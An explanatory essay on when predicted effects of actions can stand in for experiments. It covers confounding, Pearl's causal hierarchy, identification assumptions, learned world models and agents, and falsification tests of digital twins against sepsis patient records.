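# When a model's prediction of what an action would do can be trusted in place of an experiment

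## What does it mean to predict the effect of an action?

Causal inference is the study of what actions bring about, such as whether a drug prevents deaths or a job-training course gets people into work. Its most trusted tool is the randomized experiment, which assigns people at random to receive the intervention (the drug or the course) or go without it. Such experiments take time and money, and no ethics board would allow some of them. So people who have to make a decision often rely instead on a prediction, which may come from a simulation of the heart, a statistician's analysis of hospital records or, increasingly, an AI system. Whether the prediction can replace the experiment depends first on what is being predicted.

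Many predictions are only about what someone will observe. For example, an algorithm trained on enough past patients can predict with fair accuracy which of a hospital's heart-failure patients will die within five years. That prediction doesn't help a doctor decide how to treat them. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, point out that an earlier hospital stay is a useful predictor of death in such patients, but that nobody would try to save lives by refusing to admit them, since the stay is a sign of how ill they were. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to predict what would happen if the world were different in some respect, for instance if this patient had a transplant. The paper calls this counterfactual prediction.

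### Potential outcomes

The statistician Jerzy Neyman devised the usual notation for such statements in 1923, for randomized experiments. Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to observational data, which are records of what happened when people, rather than chance, chose the actions. A patient who may or may not get a drug has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens to her if she gets it, and Y(0), what happens if she doesn't. The effect of the drug on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

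The difference between two actions' outcomes has a clear meaning only if both actions are specified. Hernán and Robins (2024) note in the textbook *Causal Inference* that "the effect of aspirin" has no clear meaning until someone specifies, for example, 150 mg by mouth daily for five days compared with no aspirin. The notation also works only if a patient's outcome doesn't depend on what other patients get. This is false for vaccines, because vaccinating one person also lowers other people's chance of infection.

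Nobody can observe both outcomes. Once she has taken the drug, we can no longer observe Y(0), her outcome without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways of dealing with it. One is to assume that things stay the same. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I assume the room would have stayed dark had I left the switch alone, because it was dark a second ago. That is reasonable for lamps and much laboratory equipment, though no observation can prove it, and I would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. It is seldom reasonable for sick people, who get better or worse on their own.

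The other way is to ask about the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead of the effect on a single patient. This is the mean outcome if everyone in some population got the drug, minus the mean outcome if no one did. We still can't observe both outcomes for the same patient, but an average of differences equals a difference of averages, so we can learn about the first mean from some patients and the second from others.

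An action can have an average effect of zero and still help some people and harm others. Hernán and Robins imagine twenty members of Zeus's family, all candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die if all had the operation, and ten would die if none had it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six who would otherwise have lived, and save six others.

### A drug that looks deadly

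Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a disease, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases. Suppose also that severity is the only factor related to survival that affects who gets the drug.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
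| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points in mild cases and 10 in severe ones. Each kind of patient makes up half the population, so the death rate would be 22.5% if everyone got the drug and 30% if no one did, an average treatment effect of −7.5 points. Yet in the bottom row, 33% of the treated patients die, compared with only 18% of the untreated.

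Without the drug, 42% of the 500 patients who got it would have died, because most of them were severe cases (10% of 100 plus 50% of 400 makes 210 deaths). That is 24 points above the death rate among the patients who did go without. The drug lowered the treated patients' rate by 9 points, leaving the 15-point gap. (The reduction is 9 points rather than 7.5 because the drug helps severe patients more, and most of the treated patients were severe cases.) Holland calls the raw gap the "prima facie causal effect", and his algebra splits it in the same way, into a real effect and a pre-existing difference between the groups.

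Suppose a model is fitted to these records to predict death from a single input, whether the patient had the drug. It will predict a 33% death rate for treated patients and 18% for untreated patients. These predictions will be accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing as before. But they are misleading as a guide to prescribing, because they make the drug look harmful when it prevents deaths. If a hospital withdrew the drug because of them, hoping for an 18% death rate, its death rate would instead rise from 25.5% to 30%, which is 45 more deaths per thousand patients.

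This kind of distortion, caused by a factor that influences both the action and the outcome, is called confounding. When the factor is the reason for prescribing, as severity is here, epidemiologists call it confounding by indication, a term that *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a 2026 guide for junior researchers, also explains using disease severity. In this example, the analyst can correct for it by calculating death rates separately for mild and severe patients, then weighting them by each group's share of the whole population, which again gives 22.5% and 30%. This works only because the hospital recorded severity and no other factor distorted the comparison. If nobody had recorded severity, the analyst would face unmeasured confounding, with only the figures in the bottom row and nothing in them to suggest a problem.

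*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) recounts a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than the less invasive procedure on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Across all patients, however, it succeeded less often (78.0% against 82.6%), because surgeons had used it for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat.

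A project in the 1990s came closer to doing harm. It trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used the model to decide who could go home, they would have denied asthmatics the treatment that made its prediction true. Researchers caught the mistake because that model consisted of readable rules. The project's neural networks predicted better, but the team did not use them on patients, since they had surely learned the asthma rule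 too and nobody could tell what similar rules they had learned.

### What a coin flip guarantees

If a coin flip decides which of the thousand patients get the drug, each group of 500 should have about 250 mild and 250 severe cases. Expected deaths are 112.5 (22.5%) with the drug and 150 (30%) without it. Comparing the two groups' death rates, which was misleading before, now gives the right answer, even if no one recorded severity or suspected that it mattered.

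The reason is that the coin toss doesn't affect a patient's potential outcomes and can't depend on them, just as it can't depend on her genes, a comparison Hernán and Robins make. The two groups are therefore exchangeable, meaning that each would have fared as the other did had it received the other's treatment. If a coin formed the groups and the research assistants gave the drug to the wrong one by mistake, the expected result of the trial would be the same. With the hospital's original groups, that mistake would change the expected result, because most of the severe cases would now go without the drug.

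Randomization guarantees that if the trial were rerun many times with fresh coin flips, the estimates would centre on the true average effect of being assigned to the drug. Any single estimate can still be off. With 500 patients a side, the standard error here is about 2.8 points, so a measured benefit of 5 points, or of 10, would be no surprise. A bigger trial shrinks that error, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be. The guarantee also assumes that researchers don't lose track of patients, and it covers only the people who enrolled and the outcome measured, which may not be the people or the outcome a decision is about. Randomization is still so valuable because it gives an unbiased estimate, as Hernán and colleagues put it, "in the absence of detailed causal knowledge about the system under study", whereas any substitute for the experiment needs such knowledge.

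### Pearl's three levels

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Association is about what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to show it. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happened. Intervention is about what follows if someone sets x, written P(y | do(x)). A shop can't predict the effect of doubling the price of toothpaste from past sales alone, because customers may not react as they did when prices rose in other circumstances. In the drug example, P(death | drug) is 33% and P(death | do(drug)) is 22.5%, and the error comes from mistaking one for the other.

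Questions at the top level are about a particular case in the past. If a patient took the drug and died, would she have lived without it? Even a perfect trial can't answer this, because the answer depends on how the two potential outcomes are paired within one person, and no one can observe both. The figures of 22.5% and 30% fit a drug that would save 75 patients in a thousand and harm nobody, but they fit equally well a drug that would save 300 and kill 225. The review *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a borrowed example to illustrate the gap between the two upper levels. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected winnings as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

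Information from a higher level answers questions on the lower ones, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the reverse almost always fails. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that defining an intervention involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs Pearl's boundary between interventions and counterfactuals. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) gives formal grounds for putting that boundary somewhere else. Pearl replies that the two levels differ in a strong technical sense. Whoever is right, a trial can't show whether a drug saved 75 people and killed none or saved 300 and killed 225.

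As a result of this argument, researchers use "counterfactual" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues reserve it for the backward-looking questions, while Hernán and colleagues use "counterfactual prediction" for any predicted effect of an action. It is convenient to use the term broadly and call the narrow kind an "individual counterfactual". Predictions at the intervention level are usually enough for choosing what to do next across a population, but courts deciding who caused an injury need individual counterfactuals.

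### Where predicted effects come from

Without an experiment, a predicted effect has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main sources.

A mechanistic simulation contains the rules by which a system works and computes what would happen under those rules if someone changed something. If the rules are right, we can simply "read off" the effect of any action, as Bareinboim and colleagues remark, giving Newtonian physics as an example. Engineers can use such a simulation to work out what a car does if nobody brakes. A digital twin is a mechanistic simulation built to match one particular machine or patient. In medicine, researchers seldom know the rules so well. Hernán and colleagues give the example of epoetin, an anaemia drug for people with kidney disease. Molecular, personal and social factors all affect how the dose changes the risk of death, and in 2018 nobody understood how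 these factors interact.

An analyst can estimate a treatment's effect from observational data without knowing the full mechanism, by comparing people who did and didn't get the treatment and adjusting for their differences, as with severity above. Choosing which differences to adjust for is hard, because adjusting for more isn't always better. Babies of mothers who smoked weigh less at birth, but among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. An analyst who adjusts for birthweight may conclude that smoking protects small babies. The mistake is adjusting for something that smoking itself changes. Recognizing it takes knowledge of pregnancy, because the records could look the same whether or not smoking changes birthweight.

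A computer fits a learned model to large amounts of data without anyone writing down the mechanism or listing the confounders. Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only optimizes some property of observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated it is. His argument holds for passively observed data, but not all training data is of that kind. A program that learns Go by playing chooses its own moves and learns from their results, so it runs millions of experiments. Language models, which learn to continue text, train on writing that includes the published results of many trials and people's explanations of why things happen. They may therefore have learned facts about interventions that no table of hospital records contains. Only comparison with actual experiments can show whether they can use those facts to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

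Finally, there are forecasts, from experts or from AI systems. A panel of cardiologists might judge that a new drug will cut deaths by 5 to 10 percentage points. They may draw on a simulation, three old trials of a similar drug, or mostly long experience, and they needn't say how much weight each got. An AI system that reads the literature, runs some analyses and reports a number is doing much the same, even though it contains a learned model. A sceptic can inspect the equations in a simulation, or argue about what the analyst left out of a statistical estimate. But a forecast may come with no workings, and then she has little to go on except how the same forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

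## Why is accuracy on past data not enough?

The usual way to test a predictive model is to fit it to part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. The held-back cases come from the same source as the others, so the error on them is a fair guide to the error on the next case. *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2023) explains that this test fails for predictions about actions because an intervention changes the source. Once a hospital starts giving a drug to everyone, the people taking it are no longer the sort of people who took it before. A model can pass the test perfectly and still be wrong about whether the drug helps, however much data it has.

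### Two hospitals with the same records

Hospital A is the one from the earlier example, where patients who arrive severely ill get most of the drug and it prevents deaths.

At hospital B, doctors prescribe the drug without regard to how ill patients are, and staff record severity a week later. Here the drug makes the disease worse. Of the 500 patients who get it, 400 become severe cases, compared with 100 of the 500 who don't. The death rates for each group are the same as at hospital A: 5% of treated mild cases, 40% of treated severe cases, 10% of untreated mild cases and 50% of untreated severe cases.

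The two sets of records match in every cell, so a model fitted to one hospital's data would predict deaths at the other just as accurately. But the drug has opposite effects:

| | Deaths if everyone gets the drug | Deaths if no one does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (illness leads to the drug) | 22.5% | 30% | −7.5 points |
| Hospital B (the drug leads to illness) | 33% | 18% | +15 points |

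Withdrawing the drug would cause 45 more deaths per thousand patients at hospital A and prevent 75 per thousand at hospital B. Someone who knew when the staff recorded severity could tell the hospitals apart, but the counts don't include that information and still wouldn't with a million more patients.

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data almost never determine the results of every intervention. For almost every causal system that could connect a given set of variables, a different system would generate exactly the same observational data but give a different result for some intervention. Likewise, for almost every system, a different one would match it in every possible experiment but differ on some individual counterfactual. "Almost every" has its mathematical sense here, meaning that exceptions exist but a system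 picked at random has zero probability of being one.

The theorem holds even with unlimited data, so a bigger sample cannot overcome this limit. The gap can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in one deliberately hard family of systems with n variables, the amount of information still missing after infinite observational data grows as n², so a system with ten times as many variables leaves about a hundred times as much to find out.

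But the theorem leaves only some questions about interventions open, and it applies when an analyst makes no assumptions about where the data came from. With the right assumptions, she can often answer the question she cares about.

### Assumptions that settle the answer

An effect is identified if unlimited data, plus stated assumptions, would fix it at a single value. The most common assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding: among patients who are alike on the recorded factors z, who got the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared. The analyst can then use the adjustment formula,

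P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z).

For hospital A, z is severity, and the formula gives the earlier correction, 5% × 0.5 + 40% × 0.5 = 22.5%. The error in the raw death rate among treated patients comes entirely from using P(z | x) as the weights instead of P(z). Four-fifths of the treated patients were severe cases, so the raw rate is 5% × 0.2 + 40% × 0.8 = 33%.

The formula also works only if the data include treated and untreated patients at every level of severity. If hospital A had never given the drug to mild cases, the analyst would have to guess the 5% figure. The drug must also not affect severity. At hospital B it does, so the formula's results, again 22.5% and 30%, are both wrong.

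A known mechanism can replace the comparison of patients. No one has records of the Sun suddenly losing half its mass, but a student can use Newton's law of gravitation to work out what would happen. If we treat the Earth's orbit as a circle, its present speed would be just enough for it to escape the lighter Sun and never return. The student has to assume that the law stays the same when the mass changes.

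Sometimes an accident changes who gets treated much as a coin flip would, which researchers call a natural experiment. Suppose hospital A's supplier fails in some weeks, so that nobody gets the drug. In normal weeks half the patients get it and 25.5% of all patients die; in the weeks without it, 30% die. Only half the patients would normally have had the drug, so it must lower their death rate by 9 points to produce the 4.5-point difference. This estimate is correct, and the analyst can reach it without knowing how sick each patient was. She must assume, however, that patients weren't sicker during the shortages and that the shortages didn't cause deaths in some other way, such as by also cutting off antibiotics. The 9 points is the effect on the patients whose treatment the shortages changed, which differs from the 7.5-point effect for all patients.

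Even a correctly estimated effect may not hold somewhere else. Suppose a trial at hospital A finds that a drug lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points in mild cases and 10 in severe ones. At a rural clinic, 90% of cases are mild and the rest are severe. If severity is the only relevant difference between the two places, the drug should lower the clinic's death rate by 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 points.

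Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when such a calculation is valid. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose causes might differ between the populations. She can reweight the trial's results by a set of characteristics z if, once the treatment is set and z is known, none of the marked differences has any further bearing on the outcome. With a star for the new population, the formula is

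P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

The diagram matters because the right calculation depends on why the populations differ. Say the clinic's patients score lower on a fitness questionnaire. The same scores could come from patients who are less fit or from a bad translation of the questionnaire. If the patients are less fit, and fitness changes what the drug does, the analyst should reweight by the score. If the translation caused the difference, the effect carries over unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error.

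Such assumptions are easy to make without noticing. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) analyses health records from several hospitals, where the effects of each hospital's habits of care are mixed with those of its patients' physiology. The paper points out that "the same biological mechanism at every site" is a claim about interventions, even though it sounds like a description of the patients. It also proves that the records alone can't determine how underlying physiology relates to the outcome.

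Grünbaum and colleagues propose a partial check. The analyst also uses her causal model to estimate other effects whose size experts already know. If the model gets those wrong, the analysis has a fault that may also affect the estimate she wanted. If it gets many right, she has more reason to trust it, but some wrong models passed the check when Grünbaum and colleagues simulated it. An analyst who won't make any of these assumptions can still calculate a range that must contain the effect, though it is often wide.

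### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out unmeasured confounding can at least use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of it would overturn her result. One popular measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain away an observed association.

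Suppose hospital A never recorded severity. Its analyst sees that 33% of treated patients died and 18% of untreated ones, a risk ratio (RR) of 1.83. If a hidden factor is a times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and multiplies the risk of death by b, it can inflate the risk ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E, and the inflation equal to the observed ratio, gives

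E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.83 + √(1.83 × 0.83) ≈ 3.07.

So a hidden factor could just about produce the drug's whole apparent harm if it were about three times as common among the treated and also tripled the risk of death. If one of the two associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients (80% against 20%) and multiplies their risk of death by eight. It could inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 2.9, more than enough to make a helpful drug look harmful.

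Whether an E-value of 3.07 is reassuring depends on which confounders might be unmeasured. It isn't reassuring when doctors choose treatments by how ill people look. But a risk ratio of 10, roughly what studies find for smoking and lung cancer, has an E-value of 19.5, and it is hard to think of a hidden factor that strong. The E-value addresses only unmeasured confounding, so it wouldn't help an analyst at hospital B who had wrongly adjusted for severity.

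### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomized trial removes the worry about hidden factors, but it can't show how a drug's benefits and harms are spread across individuals, and that can matter for treatment. Imagine an enormous, flawless trial in which 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it. Both rows of this table fit the result:

| | Recover either way | Recover neither way | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it |
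|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one is affected | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Half are affected | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Which row is true matters to a hospital only if it can tell which patients the drug would help and treat them differently. Giving the drug only to those patients would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75% if half are affected, but choosing who gets it would make no difference if no one is.

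Researchers can narrow the possibilities by finding a trait, such as a gene, that separates patients who do better with the drug from those who do worse. They can also assume that the drug never harms anyone, though they can't confirm this from the trial. Equal recovery rates would then mean that the drug does nothing.

### A model that predicts orbits

Hospital records are thin, and richer data might push a large model towards the real mechanism, because knowing the mechanism helps with prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on simulated planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it hadn't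 seen, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays put.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had picked up Newton's law while learning to predict orbits, but its forces were poor even for our own solar system. On a larger set of 10,000 systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers. It found a different law for each of five samples, and none made sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple algorithm that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

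The training data for the larger test included two force values from each test system, so the network mainly had to work out the effect of distance. Without those values, one could object that the network had no fair chance, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit contains almost no information about that mass.

The team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that almost always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the networks had kept the information they needed to predict the next move. In a small side test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly did badly at filling in forces from ten examples per solar system, though the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

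Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it used only the last two, they could read the force off its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it used a hundred, the network was continuing a curve, as Kepler might have, and they could read the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9) but the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly.

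The ellipse-fitting network was also the better predictor, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that encodes less of Newton's law. If the Sun lost half its mass, a model that only continues ellipses would still predict that the Earth stays in orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based kind would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but all the orbits in their simplified dataset are around a sun of the same mass.

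Finding a physical quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it well. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit predictors to report quantities such as angular momentum as well as positions. This improved the forecasts, but they warn that better readouts of physical quantities don't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. For videos of a swinging pendulum, they used learned equations of motion to generate the forecast itself, and the typical error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

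### Agents that cope with change

These networks only had to predict what they would see next. An agent that has to make good decisions while its environment changes has a harder task. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that does this well across a broad enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best achievable one. An observer can reconstruct the causal model exactly from the agent's decisions if regret is zero under a large set of interventions. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

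The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient at hospital A will die, and scores a point if it is right. We tell it that with probability q something has already killed the patient, and that otherwise the staff have given her the drug regardless of how ill she was. When q is zero, the agent should bet on survival, since only 22.5% of patients given the drug this way die. It should switch at q = 35.5%, when death becomes more likely than not. An observer who sees it switch there can calculate the 22.5%. An agent relying on the raw death rate of 33% would switch at 25.4%, and would score worse on average when q is between the two values. With enough mixtures like this one, the observer can work out the causes of the outcome, and then the causes of those causes.

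The theorem applies only to an agent that does well under every intervention that resets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions, including those on variables the agent can't observe. The agent's decisions also can't affect the environment, so the theorem covers a doctor who sorts patients by risk but not one who treats them. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

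A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the paper's agent is told which intervention has happened, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that coping without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned the causal model too. This reply seems right. The post also argues that although the theorem shows an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, the agent may not contain anything that works like one. This objection stands, but it matters less to someone who only wants good predictions.

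The premise is a bigger problem for her. She can know that an agent does well under interventions only if she has seen it face them or has some other good reason to believe it, and a high score on hospital records is not such a reason. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that assuming good behaviour under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The theorem doesn't get round the causal hierarchy either. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. An agent trained only on the records that hospitals A and B share can't know whether to recommend the drug.

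The 2025 paper requires less of the agent, which must achieve many goals, each a series of steps, in an environment that stays the same. An observer can then estimate from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of a true probability of 50% is off by at most about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that only pursues immediate results needn't contain a model of these probabilities. When Richens and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated environment, they trained the agent on the results of random actions, which are in effect a long randomized experiment.

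*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal, provided that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. It also proves that this knowledge needn't extend to individual counterfactuals, even if the agent is optimal on every test goal. Such an agent could know that half of patients recover if they take a drug and half recover if they don't, but its choices wouldn't show whether the drug had changed the outcome for half of them or for none.

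## How can a digital twin be tested?

An engineer can simulate how an aircraft wing will age. If she keeps updating the simulation with readings from one particular wing and uses it to decide when to repair that wing, the simulation is a digital twin as defined by a US National Academies committee in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). The term emerged at NASA around 2010. Engineers and scientists now build digital twins of tumours, patients, farms and cities, and many use the term for any simulation that predicts how a real system responds to different actions.

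### What engineers already check

Engineers check simulations in three ways, defined in the committee's chapter *The Digital Twin Landscape*. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. A wing model that misjudges the growth of a crack by a month may be good enough for planning yearly inspections, but not for deciding whether to fly tomorrow. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the predictions could be and how much each source of error, such as a noisy sensor or missing physics, contributes.

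A digital twin can pass verification and still make wrong predictions. In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues studied the twin of a drone whose messages can arrive late or out of order. They reduced the system to a finite set of states and used a program to check in all of them that the drone and its twin stay synchronized. This kind of search can't show whether the twin correctly predicts how the drone's structure wears.

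Validation is harder for a twin than for an ordinary simulation, because both the twin and the thing it copies keep changing. The wing wears out, mechanics replace its sensors, and new data alter the model, so last year's validation may no longer hold. The committee concluded that all three kinds of checking must continue as long as the twin is in use, and that doing so will require new methods, especially for conditions unlike any in the data. It also found a lack of standards for reporting the results. Many of the experts it heard from thought that the publicity around digital twins outweighs the evidence that they work.

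General guidelines for testing exist, including V&V 40, a standard for medical models. But Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* that a large gap remains between such guidelines and a test that someone could run on a real twin. They also point out a problem with the obvious test, comparing the twin's output with records of what happened.

### When a good match is misleading

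Suppose a carmaker has a twin that predicts how its cars respond to the brakes, and it compares the twin's predictions with records from a fleet. Braking hard stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with worn pads into a skid. Drivers know roughly how old their pads are, so those with worn pads brake gently. The records don't include the age of the pads, and they show hard braking working well. A twin that treats every car as if it had new pads will therefore match the records closely, and better than a twin that correctly predicts what hard braking would do across the whole fleet.

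To avoid this mistake, Cornish and colleagues first define what a twin should get right. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for almost every starting state and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as real outcomes would if someone took those actions. If 30% of the fleet would skid under hard braking, 30% of the twin's hard-braking runs should end in a skid, apart from random variation. The twin doesn't have to predict which cars would skid.

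No amount of observational data can show that a twin is correct in this sense, unless everyone in the data already received the actions in question. For example, hospitals A and B could have identical records even though the same action would affect their patients differently, so a twin that is correct for A would be wrong for B.

An analyst could certify a twin by assuming no unmeasured confounding. This assumption is safe if the actions were chosen at random, or if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, as they may in some simple physical systems, but it is seldom safe when the twin models a patient.

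Showing that a twin is wrong requires much less than showing that it is right. If the data show that a twin fails a condition every correct twin must meet, then it is incorrect, even if the doctors or drivers had hidden reasons for their choices.

### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski published a suitable condition in 1990. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 40% of their patients, and 30% of the patients who got it died. What would the death rate have been if every patient had got the drug?

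The treated patients who died make up 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all patients, and they would still have died. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have fared on the drug. If they had all lived, the death rate would have been 12%, and if they had all died, it would have been 72%. In general,

P(treated and died) ≤ P(death | do(drug)) ≤ P(treated and died) + P(untreated).

A twin that predicts an 80% death rate must therefore be wrong. Twins that predict 20% and 60% both pass the test, although they can't both be right and a hospital would want to know which one was.

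The width of the range equals the share of patients who didn't get the treatment. So the test is weakest for treatments that few patients have received, which is where a twin would be most useful. If nobody has taken the drug yet, the range runs from 0% to 100%, and no prediction can fail.

The test also limits the size of an effect only loosely, because the uncertainties about the death rates with and without the drug add up. At hospital A, half the patients got the drug. The death rate must lie between 16.5% and 66.5% if everyone gets it, and between 9% and 59% if no one does. The drug could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 42.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 57.5. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, like death, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions, records can't establish that a drug has any effect.

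### Using what happens along the way

Cornish and colleagues found a way to get narrower ranges when treatment takes several steps. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and we want to know how they would fare if they all got fluids in the first hour and a drug to raise their blood pressure in the second. Doctors give fluids to 900 of them. An hour later, 200 of the 900 still have low blood pressure, and 180 of these get the drug. Another 20 get it from among the 700 whose blood pressure has recovered. Only 200 of the 1,000 patients got both the fluids and the drug, so Manski's range is 80 points wide.

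The analyst can also look only at patients whose blood pressure would still be low after an hour of fluids. The 200 who had fluids and stayed low certainly belong to this group. The 100 who never had fluids might belong to it, and the range of possible death rates is widest if they all do, so the analyst counts them all. That makes 300 patients, of whom 180 got the full treatment. If 54 of those 180 died, the group's death rate under this treatment must lie between 54/300 = 18% and (54 + 120)/300 = 58%.

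This range is half as wide because doctors usually do give the drug to patients like these. It applies to a narrower group, but the analyst can get the twin's prediction for the same group by keeping only the simulated patients whose blood pressure stays low. Repeating the test for many groups also helps to locate the twin's faults. Cornish and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow these ranges further without extra assumptions.

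### A simulated body and 11,677 patients

They tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulation of the human body used for medical training and research. They compared it with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, covering each patient's first four hours in intensive care. They used 583 of these patients to choose what to test and ran the tests on the other 11,094.

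Each test covered one measurement, such as blood sodium, in one situation. A situation combined a sequence of hourly doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs with a group of patients defined by sex, age and whether the measurement had been high or low so far. Sodium has no natural best and worst case, as death does, so the team capped the values at the 20th and 80th percentiles among similar patients before averaging them. For each of the 721 combinations of measurement and situation, they tested whether Pulse's average was too low to be correct and whether it was too high, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. They set the threshold so that the chance of even one false alarm across all the hypotheses was at most 5%.

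Pulse failed 85 of the tests:

| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
| Five others, including heart rate and breathing rate | 576 | 0 |

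An average can't be both too low and too high, so Pulse failed in 85 of the 721 combinations, or about 12%. Its errors were consistent. For example, it underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. Using Manski's original ranges instead, the team could reject only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

Some of these failures may come from wrong starting values rather than from errors in how Pulse models the effects of fluids and drugs. The tested version lets the user set a patient's starting age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. It sets everything else, including sodium and chloride, to a default. All but two of the 85 failures involve measurements that started at a default. Heart rate passed all 162 of its tests, but Pulse started from each patient's real heart rate, and some of the ranges that counted as a pass were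 wide.

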